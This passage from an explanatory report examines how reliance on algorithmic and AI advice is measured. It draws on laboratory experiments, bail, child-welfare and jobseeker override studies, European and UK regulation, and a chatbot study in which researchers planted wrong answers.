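discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

The reliance loss is 6/2 = 3 and the discrimination loss is 2/2 = 1. The judge made eight fewer right decisions than the benchmark, six because she switched too rarely and two because she switched in the wrong cases. Training her to spot errors would recover at most two of these decisions unless she also switched more often.

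Someone who always follows the system scores 90 and has a reliance loss of 1 but no discrimination loss, because at a reliance level of 100% a rational person has no choices left to make. A discrimination loss of zero therefore doesn't show that a person is discerning, since she may never have used her discretion. The analyst has to read discrimination loss together with the reliance level.

The benchmark is hard to estimate because it depends on how likely the system is to be right given everything in the file. No two hotel reviews are alike, so researchers can't look up how often the system was right about a particular review. Guo and colleagues instead calculate an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they assume the rational person knew the recorded outcomes, so she would choose correctly in all 26 disagreements and score 98. For the lower bound, they sort similar cases into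 groups and find the better choice for each group.

The upper bound counts missed errors against people even when nobody could have seen them. In the example, this raises the number of decisions the judge lost through poor discrimination from two to four. Guo and colleagues use the upper bound for their main results and report that the lower bound leads to the same conclusions.

### Three experiments, read again

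Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Lai and Tan found that participants did better, and accepted the AI's predictions more often, when it gave them more information. They treated acceptance as a measure of trust.

In the new analysis, participants in every group scored below the rational baseline, so they would have done better by always following the AI. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, because the AI was so much better than the participants that their own answers could add little. Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone.

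The losses also help to explain why people who saw the AI's overall accuracy did better than those who saw a coloured map of the words that most influenced its predictions. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the people who saw the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people recognise when the AI was the better judge. This is a guess about a single comparison, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which individual predictions are wrong.

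Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered multiple-choice questions from a US law-school admission test. People did better with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone, but explanations didn't improve their performance further. The researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much, since people who saw them did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

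Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants in all groups followed the AI more often than a rational person would have, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If this is right, an explanation that reduced people's general trust would correct the excess without improving their scores much, because they needed help to see which answers were doubtful.

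In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own first and could then revise it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that the baseline was slightly higher for people who saw the AI's prediction from the start, so equal accuracy was a worse result for them. People who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall reliance on the AI closer to the right level without helping them choose when to rely on it.

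Participants in the experiment also gave two kinds of answer, a probability of rearrest and a yes-or-no prediction. Compared with working alone, they did better with the AI's help on the probabilities but not on the yes-or-no predictions. Their predictions did not follow consistently from their probabilities, so a measure based only on the final choice would have missed some of what they gained from the advice.

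### A score that rises because people follow more

Neither d′ nor c moved in a consistent direction across the 16 groups that *Beyond AI advice* studied with explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested a different aid. Its 240 participants in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. An AI system had assessed each car three times, from its photographs, from its technical details, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, some an explanation, and some saw both.

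The researchers chose cars so that the combined verdict was right in 75% of cases, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. They measured "appropriate reliance" as the share of participants' final decisions that were right. This share rose from 61.8% with the verdict alone to 66.9% with all the extra information.

| | Combined verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
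| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Right final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Since it was right three times as often as it was wrong, this raised their accuracy overall. Following every verdict would have made them 75% accurate, about eight points better than the best group. Across the experiment, they rejected right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

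The rates in the table imply that d′ rose from about 0.31 to 0.38 while c fell from −0.31 to −0.56. The rise in d′ is small enough to be chance, since each group made only 240 decisions with wrong advice. Participants gave no answer before the advice, so these figures cover every decision and mix people's response to the AI with what they could see in the listings themselves.

The gain depended on the AI accuracy the researchers had chosen. If the AI had been right half the time and people had behaved the same way, the extra information would have raised the share of right decisions only from 55.8% to 56.4%. At 40% accuracy, the share would have fallen from 53.4% to 52.2%. A company that tested the extra information with a good system and then installed it with a poor one could make its staff less accurate, even though the test had shown an improvement in appropriate reliance.

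Seeing separate verdicts changed people's behaviour only when the two verdicts agreed. People took agreement as confirmation, though in this experiment it was no evidence that the AI was right. In everyday use, agreement between two sources is often good evidence, so their reaction may have been sensible in general. The explanations also made people follow right verdicts more often, but did not detectably change how often they rejected wrong ones. Only the explanations significantly increased the share of right decisions on their own (p = 0.025, against p = 0.074 for the separate verdicts).

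### When the two relative measures pull apart

Using only one of the two relative measures can mislead, as happened when von Felten and colleagues compared two versions of their diagnostic system. One version was trained on equal numbers of cold, influenza and dengue cases, and the other mostly on dengue. The researchers selected the advice so that each version was right 30 times and wrong 30 times.

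| Version of the system | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on equal numbers | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained mostly on dengue | 0.12 | 0.75 |

People who used the biased version rejected most advice, whether it was right or wrong. They gave up a right answer after wrong advice about 25% of the time, and adopted right advice that could have corrected them only 12% of the time. An analyst who looked only at relative self-reliance would wrongly conclude that the biased version made people better at resisting errors. A rough signal detection calculation gives a d′ of about −0.5, which is worse than accepting advice at random, compared with about 0.33 for the balanced version.

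Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the biased system's preference for dengue and stopped following its advice, even when it was right. The instructions may also have contributed, because they described dengue as very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases, yet many of the biased version's correct diagnoses were dengue. A participant who rejected those diagnoses because dengue is rare was reasoning well from what she had been told, but lost points because the experimenters had included many dengue cases. Her choice counts as under-reliance under the outcome standard, but might not under the strategy standard.

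### No agreed measure

The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used many different measures, and most used several.

| Measure | Experiments that used it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Accuracy in cases of initial disagreement | 5 |
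| Effect of advice on accuracy | 5 |

Ten experiments took the traditional view, ten used the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used that of Cabitza and colleagues. The review covered only peer-reviewed experiments that tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate, and excluded those that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Measures therefore probably vary even more in the wider literature.

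This makes results hard to compare. For the judge with 100 cases, the over-reliance rate is 40% if it covers all wrong advice and 25% if it covers only wrong advice that contradicted her. If one experiment reports the first figure and another the second, a reader could mistake a difference in definition for a difference in behaviour. The review lists seven experiments in which a change to the system or the task improved reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six with no clear effect. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in how the researchers calculated reliance.

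Over-reliance also gets more attention than under-reliance, which only eight experiments measured. A researcher who measures only over-reliance will count any change that makes people ignore the system as an improvement, even if it makes them ignore its good advice.

### What the measures cost

All of these measures require knowing the right answers. Laboratory researchers can choose tasks with known answers. In the colonoscopy data, tissue examination settled each diagnosis, and in the hotel-review data, the researchers knew which reviews were fake because people had been paid to write them. The AI in the rearrest experiment, however, predicted whether people would be rearrested within three years, so an office that wanted to score its staff on new cases would have to wait that long for the answers. Mishra and colleagues relied on three car experts to decide which prices were reasonable,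 so participants who disagreed with the experts counted as wrong.

The measures that separate the influence of advice from unaided agreement also need people's initial judgments, made before they see the advice. Based on the rearrest experiment, an office that collects these judgments may improve its staff's reliance on advice while the measurement lasts.

Finally, analysts need enough cases in which the person was right and the system wrong. Estimating how often she accepts the wrong advice to within about 10 percentage points takes about 60 such cases if the true rate is 20%. In the ten pooled datasets, 13% of cases were of this kind, so she would have to decide about 470 cases in total. If she were right 80% of the time and the system 95%, with independent errors, only 4% of cases would qualify and she would need about 1,500. If the system were right 99% of the time instead, she would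 need about 7,700.

Experimenters avoid waiting for errors by showing participants more of them than the system really makes. Von Felten and colleagues' balanced version was right on about 82% of its test cases but only 50% of those that participants saw, so the experiment measured how people treat a much less accurate advisor than the system would be in ordinary use.

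## What do override rates show in courts, welfare offices and hiring?

An office can sometimes learn whether a decision was right by waiting, but some decisions prevent anyone from ever finding out. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* gives lending as an example. A bank that makes a loan finds out whether the borrower repays, but if it refuses, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Similarly, a court that detains a defendant never learns how he would have behaved if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because outcomes exist only for cases decided one way.

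An office can report an override rate without knowing the outcomes. To find out whether the overrides were good, researchers have had to take advantage of something unusual, such as a software fault, a court's rota or a booking system.

### A software fault in Allegheny County

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which statistical models calculated from records of earlier welfare cases, criminal justice and health services. If the models predicted a high enough risk that the county would remove a child from home, the program flagged the call as a "mandatory screen-in". Workers then needed a supervisor's approval to leave the call uninvestigated.

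The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong, mainly because a fault had replaced some of the models' inputs with zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and checked how workers had treated the wrong ones. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the tool.

Workers paid attention to the scores. The county investigated about 45% of calls before and after the scores were introduced, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more, but it investigated different ones. Among calls whose correct score warranted a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

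Workers still did not investigate 34% of the calls that the program flagged, even though overriding a flag took a supervisor's approval. When the flag was a mistake, they did not investigate 43%. The difference was larger when the fault made a score too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

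Even if a worker had never looked at the screen, her decisions would have matched wrong scores less often than correct ones, because a correct score summarises facts that she could learn from the call or the records. The gap between 66% and 57% therefore doesn't show by itself that anyone assessed the scores. The change after August 2016 shows that the scores did influence decisions, and the two results together show that workers used the scores without giving up their other information. It is less certain whether they noticed particular errors.

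De-Arteaga and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes by using the recalculated score as their standard, since they could compute it for every call. But that score is only what the models would have predicted without the fault, so it may be wrong about a child, and an override that departs from it may be right.

The researchers had better evidence for the calls that the county investigated, because a social worker visited the family and decided whether to offer services. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of the families whose scores were too low received services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that workers were right to investigate the families whose scores were too low. There is no such evidence about the calls that workers dismissed, some of which may have concerned children in danger.

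In a later version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used regression analysis and found a slight *automation bias*, a tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary information, where a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call. In most cases workers still overrode the tool appropriately. The 2020 analysis had also found that workers corrected scores that were too low more clearly than scores that were too high.

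Some features of the office probably helped. Workers could open the original records, so they could see the family history that the model had counted as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start later would do as well. An override did not always mean that a worker distrusted the score, since she might have thought the risk estimate was correct but dismissed the call because the county had recently investigated the same family.

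### Bail judges and the defendants they detained

In many US courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of recommendations overall.

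A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer defendants, even if she agrees with how it ranks them by risk. She may also override it because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only the second kind of override tests whether she predicts better than the algorithm. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared the outcomes with what would have happened had the court released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

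In an invented example, a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 136 (17%) miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm would also have released 800, but only 680 of them are people the judge released. Of those 680, 88 miss court or are arrested again. The judge detained the other 120, so nobody knows what they would have done. The algorithm's rate would have been 11% (88 / 800) if none of the 120 had missed court or been arrested again, and 26% (208 / 800) if all of them had. The judge's 17% could therefore be better or worse than the algorithm's rate.

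Other judges' decisions help to fill the gap. The court's rota assigned judges to cases effectively at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. This judge released 85% of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and 13% of those she released got into trouble. If judges who released 95% of such defendants saw a rate of 14%, extending the line to a judge who released all of them gives 14.5%, which is an estimate of the algorithm's rate. The judge's own rate was higher, at 17%.

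Angelova and colleagues made this calculation at many cutoffs and estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though this figure has a much wider margin of error, about 28 points. The paper's 2025 journal version has the same headline result.

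This conclusion depended on the random assignment of cases. If the researchers had assumed the best or the worst about all detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the best or the worst beyond that, the share was still at least 87%.

Judges might also have had goals other than a low rate of misconduct. The law required them to consider only misconduct, but they could have cared more about violent crime than about missed appointments. The researchers tested this by weighting each kind of misconduct by its harm to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. This measure leaves out the harm to people detained unnecessarily, but that matters less at a fixed release rate, because the judge and the algorithm detain equally many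 people.

A judge's override rate was not significantly related to her skill. The better and weaker judges released defendants at almost the same rate at every level of the risk score, so a court administrator could not have identified the better judges from their override rates. The two groups differed in which defendants they made exceptions for. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict trouble.

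The weaker judges also reacted more to events that had almost nothing to do with the case before them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference.

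The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. When Angelova and colleagues modelled each group's usual decisions from the algorithm's inputs, the better judges did better than their model and the weaker ones did worse. A survey suggested that the better judges considered mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. This supports letting some judges override the algorithm, but even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individuals were too imprecise to show reliably which ones.

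### A trial with a different result

A randomised trial in Wisconsin tested another risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), by showing the judge its recommendations in some cases and withholding them in others. A preliminary analysis in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that the judge's decisions were better overall than the PSA's recommendations, unless one counted a missed court date or new arrest as much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. This suggests that the recommendations may have been too strict.

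This is compatible with the finding from the mid-Atlantic city, because the tools, courts, people and research questions differ. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared predictions. The Wisconsin analysis also rated the judge's decisions higher for being more lenient than the tool's recommendations, if the benefits of leniency outweighed the harms. A judge could predict less accurately than an algorithm and still make better decisions if the algorithm's designers had set its cutoff badly.

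*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the trial's random assignment to deal with the missing outcomes. Suppose that judges who don't see the advice impose cash bail on 25% of defendants, and that 14% of all defendants are released without cash bail and get into trouble. For judges who see the advice, the figures are 30% and 12%. Random assignment makes the share of defendants who would get into trouble if released about the same in both groups. With advice, the share who are released and get into trouble is two percentage points lower, so judges must be imposing cash bail on two points more defendants who would have got into trouble. Cash bail rises by five points in total, so the other three points are defendants who would have caused no trouble.

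The court doesn't need to identify these individuals, but it does need to withhold the advice in some cases. The comparison shows the effect of giving advice, not the quality of any one override. In the actual data, seeing the PSA did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail.

In one study, judges followed PSA recommendations 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts. They overrode the other 30%, compared with 18% in the mid-Atlantic city. Without the outcomes, a reader could take the higher override rate as a sign of either care or stubbornness.

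### Jobseekers in Sweden

The Swedish public employment service uses an algorithm to predict whether a newly unemployed person will find work without help within six months. It recommends that people with good prospects search on their own and that others join a programme, such as coaching or training. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) analysed 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. The caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases on average.

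That figure is partly inferred, because the service had no single record of each caseworker's decision. In most cases Rambjer looked at whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months. If someone started late for some other reason, the data could show a departure that the caseworker never made.

Nobody knows whether the people who joined programmes would have found work alone, so those are the missing outcomes here. Rambjer used the same method as Angelova and colleagues. Jobseekers booked a time online without knowing which caseworker they would meet, so they reached caseworkers more or less at random. Some caseworkers let as many as 97% of people search alone, and the outcomes of their jobseekers helped to estimate how everyone would have done searching alone.

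If caseworkers had followed the algorithm exactly, 91% of jobseekers would have searched alone, and 56.6% of these would have found full-time work within six months. The caseworkers left 87.4% to search alone, and 56.5% of them found work. The two success rates were almost equal even though the caseworkers had sent more people to programmes and so should have had a stronger group searching alone. If the algorithm had also left 87.4% to search alone, its group's success rate would have been 1.3 percentage points higher than theirs. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm on this measure, though about 71% beat a random choice.

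Caseworkers may have had a good reason not to choose the people with the worst prospects, who may gain nothing from a programme that could greatly help someone with better prospects. Rambjer therefore also checked employment among all jobseekers, including those in programmes. Tax data record every jobseeker's employment, so this comparison avoids the earlier problem of missing outcomes. Jobseekers were less likely to find work if the booking system happened to assign them to a caseworker who departed from the algorithm more often.

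This is one of the few settings in which an override rate gives evidence about quality, because similar jobseekers met different caseworkers and Rambjer knew what happened to them afterwards. The comparison also assumes that caseworkers who depart from the advice more often don't differ in other ways that affect employment, such as skill in choosing a programme. Rambjer found only a small, statistically insignificant link between departures and employment.

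Poor prediction alone probably does not explain the result. Caseworkers had to give a reason when they released someone from a recommendation for coaching. People whose caseworker cited good prospects found work 6.8 percentage points more often than the average jobseeker would have. Few caseworkers gave this reason, so this is weak evidence about the other cases. Caseworkers also sent more Swedish-born people to programmes than the algorithm recommended, which offset its tendency to favour immigrants. Employment among the Swedish-born fell as a result, and employment among immigrants did not change.

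By the employment service's own figures, the algorithm classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. Even so, caseworkers made the allocation worse when they departed from the algorithm.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found a similar pattern in hiring. They studied companies that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs, where managers sometimes hired against the test's recommendation. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers who overrode the test more often ended up with worse hires, measured by how long the hires stayed in the job. Applicants whom managers rejected therefore have no outcome. Rambjer also points out that, unlike in the Swedish study, nothing ensured that managers drew similar applicants. A manager who overrides often may have a weaker pool to choose from.

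### Agreement for reasons other than accuracy

How often officials agree with an algorithm also depends on the consequences they face for disagreeing. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, and shortly afterwards their decisions returned to normal. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the extra agreement didn't make the public noticeably safer. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice may face a scandal if the defendant commits a crime, but nobody can show that a detained defendant would have been harmless.

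A lenient recommendation can similarly protect a decision-maker who chooses leniency. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright interprets this as judges being more willing to be lenient when a recommendation lets them share the blame if something goes wrong.

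If this is right, an official may follow a recommendation without believing it, as employees do when overriding one requires a long form. The approval rules in Allegheny County and Sweden could have a similar effect. In Sweden, a caseworker needed a committee's consent to give someone coaching against the algorithm's recommendation, which made that kind of override harder than others.

### Two very low override rates

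For many systems, the override rate is almost the only evidence of how people use them. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff asked some of the program's questions in an interview, and could change a profile they disagreed with. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that staff changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. The Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government ended the scheme in 2019.

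Prison staff in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. It influences decisions such as whether to grant leave or parole. In 2021 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported that staff departed from its result in 3.2% of cases.

If the Polish program had put 10% of people in the wrong profile, changing 0.58% of profiles would have left at least 9.4% wrong. But the override rate doesn't measure how many profiles were wrong, and in Poland it's unclear what a correct profile would have been, because the profiles were a way of rationing help rather than a prediction that someone could check later.

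Neither figure shows that staff accepted whatever appeared on the screen, because in both systems they supplied some of the information. A Polish employee who thought that someone needed more help could have recorded an ambiguous answer to produce the profile she wanted, without having to change the result. A Catalan psychologist rates a prisoner on many risk factors before the tool combines them. If she considers the prisoner dangerous, her ratings will usually reflect that, and the tool will tend to give a similar result. Since that result is partly based on her own opinion, an override rate of 3.2% may be reasonable.

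It is just as possible that an employee fills in the form without thinking, sees a result and moves on to the next person in the queue. To choose between these readings, someone would have to compare decisions made with and without the program's result, or check a sample of cases independently. For prisoners, missing outcomes would again be a problem, because a prisoner who gets no leave cannot break its conditions.

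The bail judges overrode their algorithm about 30 times as often as the Polish staff did, and most of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and they had generally decided beforehand from a written report. An 18% override rate in Poland would have looked much better, but it would not have shown that staff were helping anyone.

### What regulators ask for

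European data protection law restricts significant decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so the human's role matters. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the restriction just by having an employee click "approve". If the employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. For the human's involvement to count, they must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

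In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. High agreement between scores and lenders' decisions therefore mattered as evidence, but the Court did not say how high it had to be.

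In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has issued draft guidance on the term. Its earlier guidance on AI told organisations to analyse how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject a system's output. It warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show they have really assessed it, their decisions may count as solely automated.

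The second condition in that warning matters as much as the first. Routine agreement is a reason to ask reviewers for evidence of their assessment, and an organisation that can produce this evidence can answer the concern. The organisation has to collect it in advance, because click records will not contain it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. It does not require any particular override rate.

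None of these texts sets a minimum or maximum override rate. Any such limit would be hard to justify, because the right rate depends on how often the system is wrong and on which cases reach a person, as the earlier example of routine and doubtful cases showed.

In hiring, an override rate can also leave out applicants whom no human considered. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50 and rejects ten. Her override rate is 20%, but it doesn't include the other 950 applicants, whom the software rejected without human review. Under the European guidelines, those 950 rejections would probably not count as human decisions, however carefully she reviewed the 50.

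Warranted deference can also fail the legal tests. Clara checked her system's record before deciding to accept all its recommendations, but she may still be "routinely" applying its output, without any influence on individual results. Lawmakers may have good reason to object even if she makes fewer errors this way, because a person who is refused a benefit can't get a reviewer to consider a mistake or an unusual circumstance if the reviewer has decided in advance to accept the machine's answer.

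### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. He argues that the policies depend on people being able to do this oversight, and that there is little evidence they can. Research shows that people often can't tell good recommendations from bad. The policies may then do harm, because the presence of a human makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and the developer blame the person overseeing it.

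He would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that its proposed oversight works in practice. The public and its representatives should then be able to review and reject the plan.

The judges in the bail study had authority, training, the full report and complete freedom to override the algorithm, and they often did. They would probably pass a test of whether a human influenced the decision, but most of them still predicted less accurately than the algorithm.

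The best counterexample is Allegheny County, where the tool failed in a way nobody had planned for and workers who could open the original records limited the damage. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that such workers should keep the power to override the tool, because software faults are always possible. The disagreement is partly about which failures oversight should guard against. Someone who is poor at improving a working algorithm's predictions may still be useful when a fault turns its inputs to zeros.

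Green's demand for evidence does not depend on the answer. To meet it, agencies would have to study overrides as these researchers did, before or soon after introducing a system. That takes time, and an agency with one office, few cases and no random assignment may be unable to do it. A strict version of his rule would then block some algorithms that would have helped.

### What a target would do

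Officials may be tempted to set a target for overrides as proof of human involvement. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no recommendations and is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. Without a target, staff override it only when they feel fairly sure, which happens ten times. Eight of those overrides correct an error and two introduce one, so 956 decisions are right.

Now the office demands more overrides. Staff have no more cases they feel sure about, so they override ones that look slightly odd. The system is wrong in 20% of these, four times its usual error rate, so their suspicions have some basis. But it is right in the other 80%, so each such override is still four times as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

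| Minimum override rate | Overrides | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 956 |
| 3% | 30 | 944 |
| 5% | 50 | 932 |
| 10% | 100 | 902 |

With an override target of 3%, the office already does worse than if it had let the system decide every case. The target also harms individuals, such as an applicant whom the system rightly approved but an employee rejected in order to meet the target.

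Staff could reach the target with less harm by overriding recommendations and then reversing the overrides, or by picking cases where the result hardly matters. The records would then be useless for finding real disagreements.

A maximum override rate can prevent good overrides. If a court responded to the bail study by limiting each judge to overriding 10% of recommendations, most judges' decisions would probably improve. But the better judges override about as often as the rest, so the limit would prevent as many of their overrides, which were the ones that reduced misconduct. Angelova and colleagues would rather train weaker judges to attend to what the better ones notice, and restrict them only if that fails.

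An office could test whether its staff can catch errors by giving them closed cases with some wrong recommendations mixed in. Allegheny County ran something like this test by accident, on real calls. Using closed cases would put no child at risk, but staff who know they are being tested may read the files more carefully than usual.

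## Do these measures work for chatbots and AI assistants?

Agreement, switch and override rates all need a piece of advice that a decision can match or depart from. A risk score provides one, but a chatbot often doesn't. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot how to handle a supplier who keeps delivering late. The reply describes three options, and she picks one, a penalty charge. Since the chatbot didn't recommend any of the three, her choice neither agrees with its advice nor overrides it. The list still influenced her if she would otherwise have visited the supplier to find out what was wrong.

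Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures assume the person's contribution can be cleanly separated from the advisor's, which is not the case in a conversation. People may ask before they have a view, so there is no initial judgment to compare with. The advice can also change during the conversation. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to buy a flat and reads that renting would be cheaper. He replies that he hates landlords, reads that buying makes sense for him, and buys. He overrode the chatbot's first answer and followed its last one, so his agreement rate depends on which answer the analyst counts.

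Advice written in prose can also be partly right. Someone may accept the argument but reject the recommendation that follows from it, or the reverse, and it is unclear whether either counts as reliance. In conversations about a career or a friendship, often nobody can say what the correct answer would have been.

### Counting words instead of decisions

When an assistant drafts a text, researchers can measure how much of the draft the user keeps. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, among other measures, *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length. If a grants officer replaces 20 words of a 200-word draft letter, the distance is 10%.

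The edit distance between a chatbot's draft and the final text doesn't show whether the user followed the advice. If someone changes only "refuse" to "approve" in a draft grant decision, the distance might be 0.5%, even though the decision is reversed. If they rewrite every sentence but still refuse the grant, they have followed the draft on the point that matters to the applicant, yet the distance is close to 100%. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore also propose comparing the meaning of sentences and paragraphs, and recording which parts of an answer people accept.

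Companies that run chatbots have enormous numbers of conversations to study. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these conversations show what users type next, but mostly not what they believe or later decide. Someone who types "thanks" may have taken the advice or given up on it.

### A chatbot with planted errors

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving people questions with known answers and controlling what the chatbot replies. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In their first study, 121 people worked on the puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short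 explanation each time.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Gave its answer, if they consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Solved the puzzle | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, the adoption of an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. Their follow rate of 79.8% covers only the puzzles on which people opened the chat. Over all puzzles with a wrong chatbot answer, people consulted the chatbot and followed it about 42% of the time. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people, and managers need to know which of the two figures they are reading.

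The 79.8% also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. Nobody recorded an answer before the chat, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give on these puzzles. The group without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

The accuracy figures allow a rough correction. Suppose that, without the chat's help, both the people who opened it and those who didn't would do as well as the group that had no chat. Then those who opened it solved about 92% of the puzzles when it was right and 19% when it was wrong. Right answers from the chat corrected about 85% of the people who would have been wrong alone, and wrong answers misled about 59% of those who would have been right. By the signal detection formula, d′ is about 0.8, so people accepted right answers more readily than wrong ones.

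People with access to the chatbot were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when it happened to give them more wrong answers.

It is harder to say whether participants abdicated. They had no reason to suspect that someone had tampered with the chatbot, and a person whose chatbot had been reliable on such questions before would have had some grounds for following it. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically better system can be sensible. Their data show how closely people's accuracy followed the chatbot's, and that pattern would look the same if people had checked its record beforehand.

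In their third study, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones (92% against 88%). General distrust of the chatbot can't explain both changes. Greater effort on the puzzles may be part of the explanation, because this group also solved 64% of the puzzles without a chatbot, compared with 42% in the control group.

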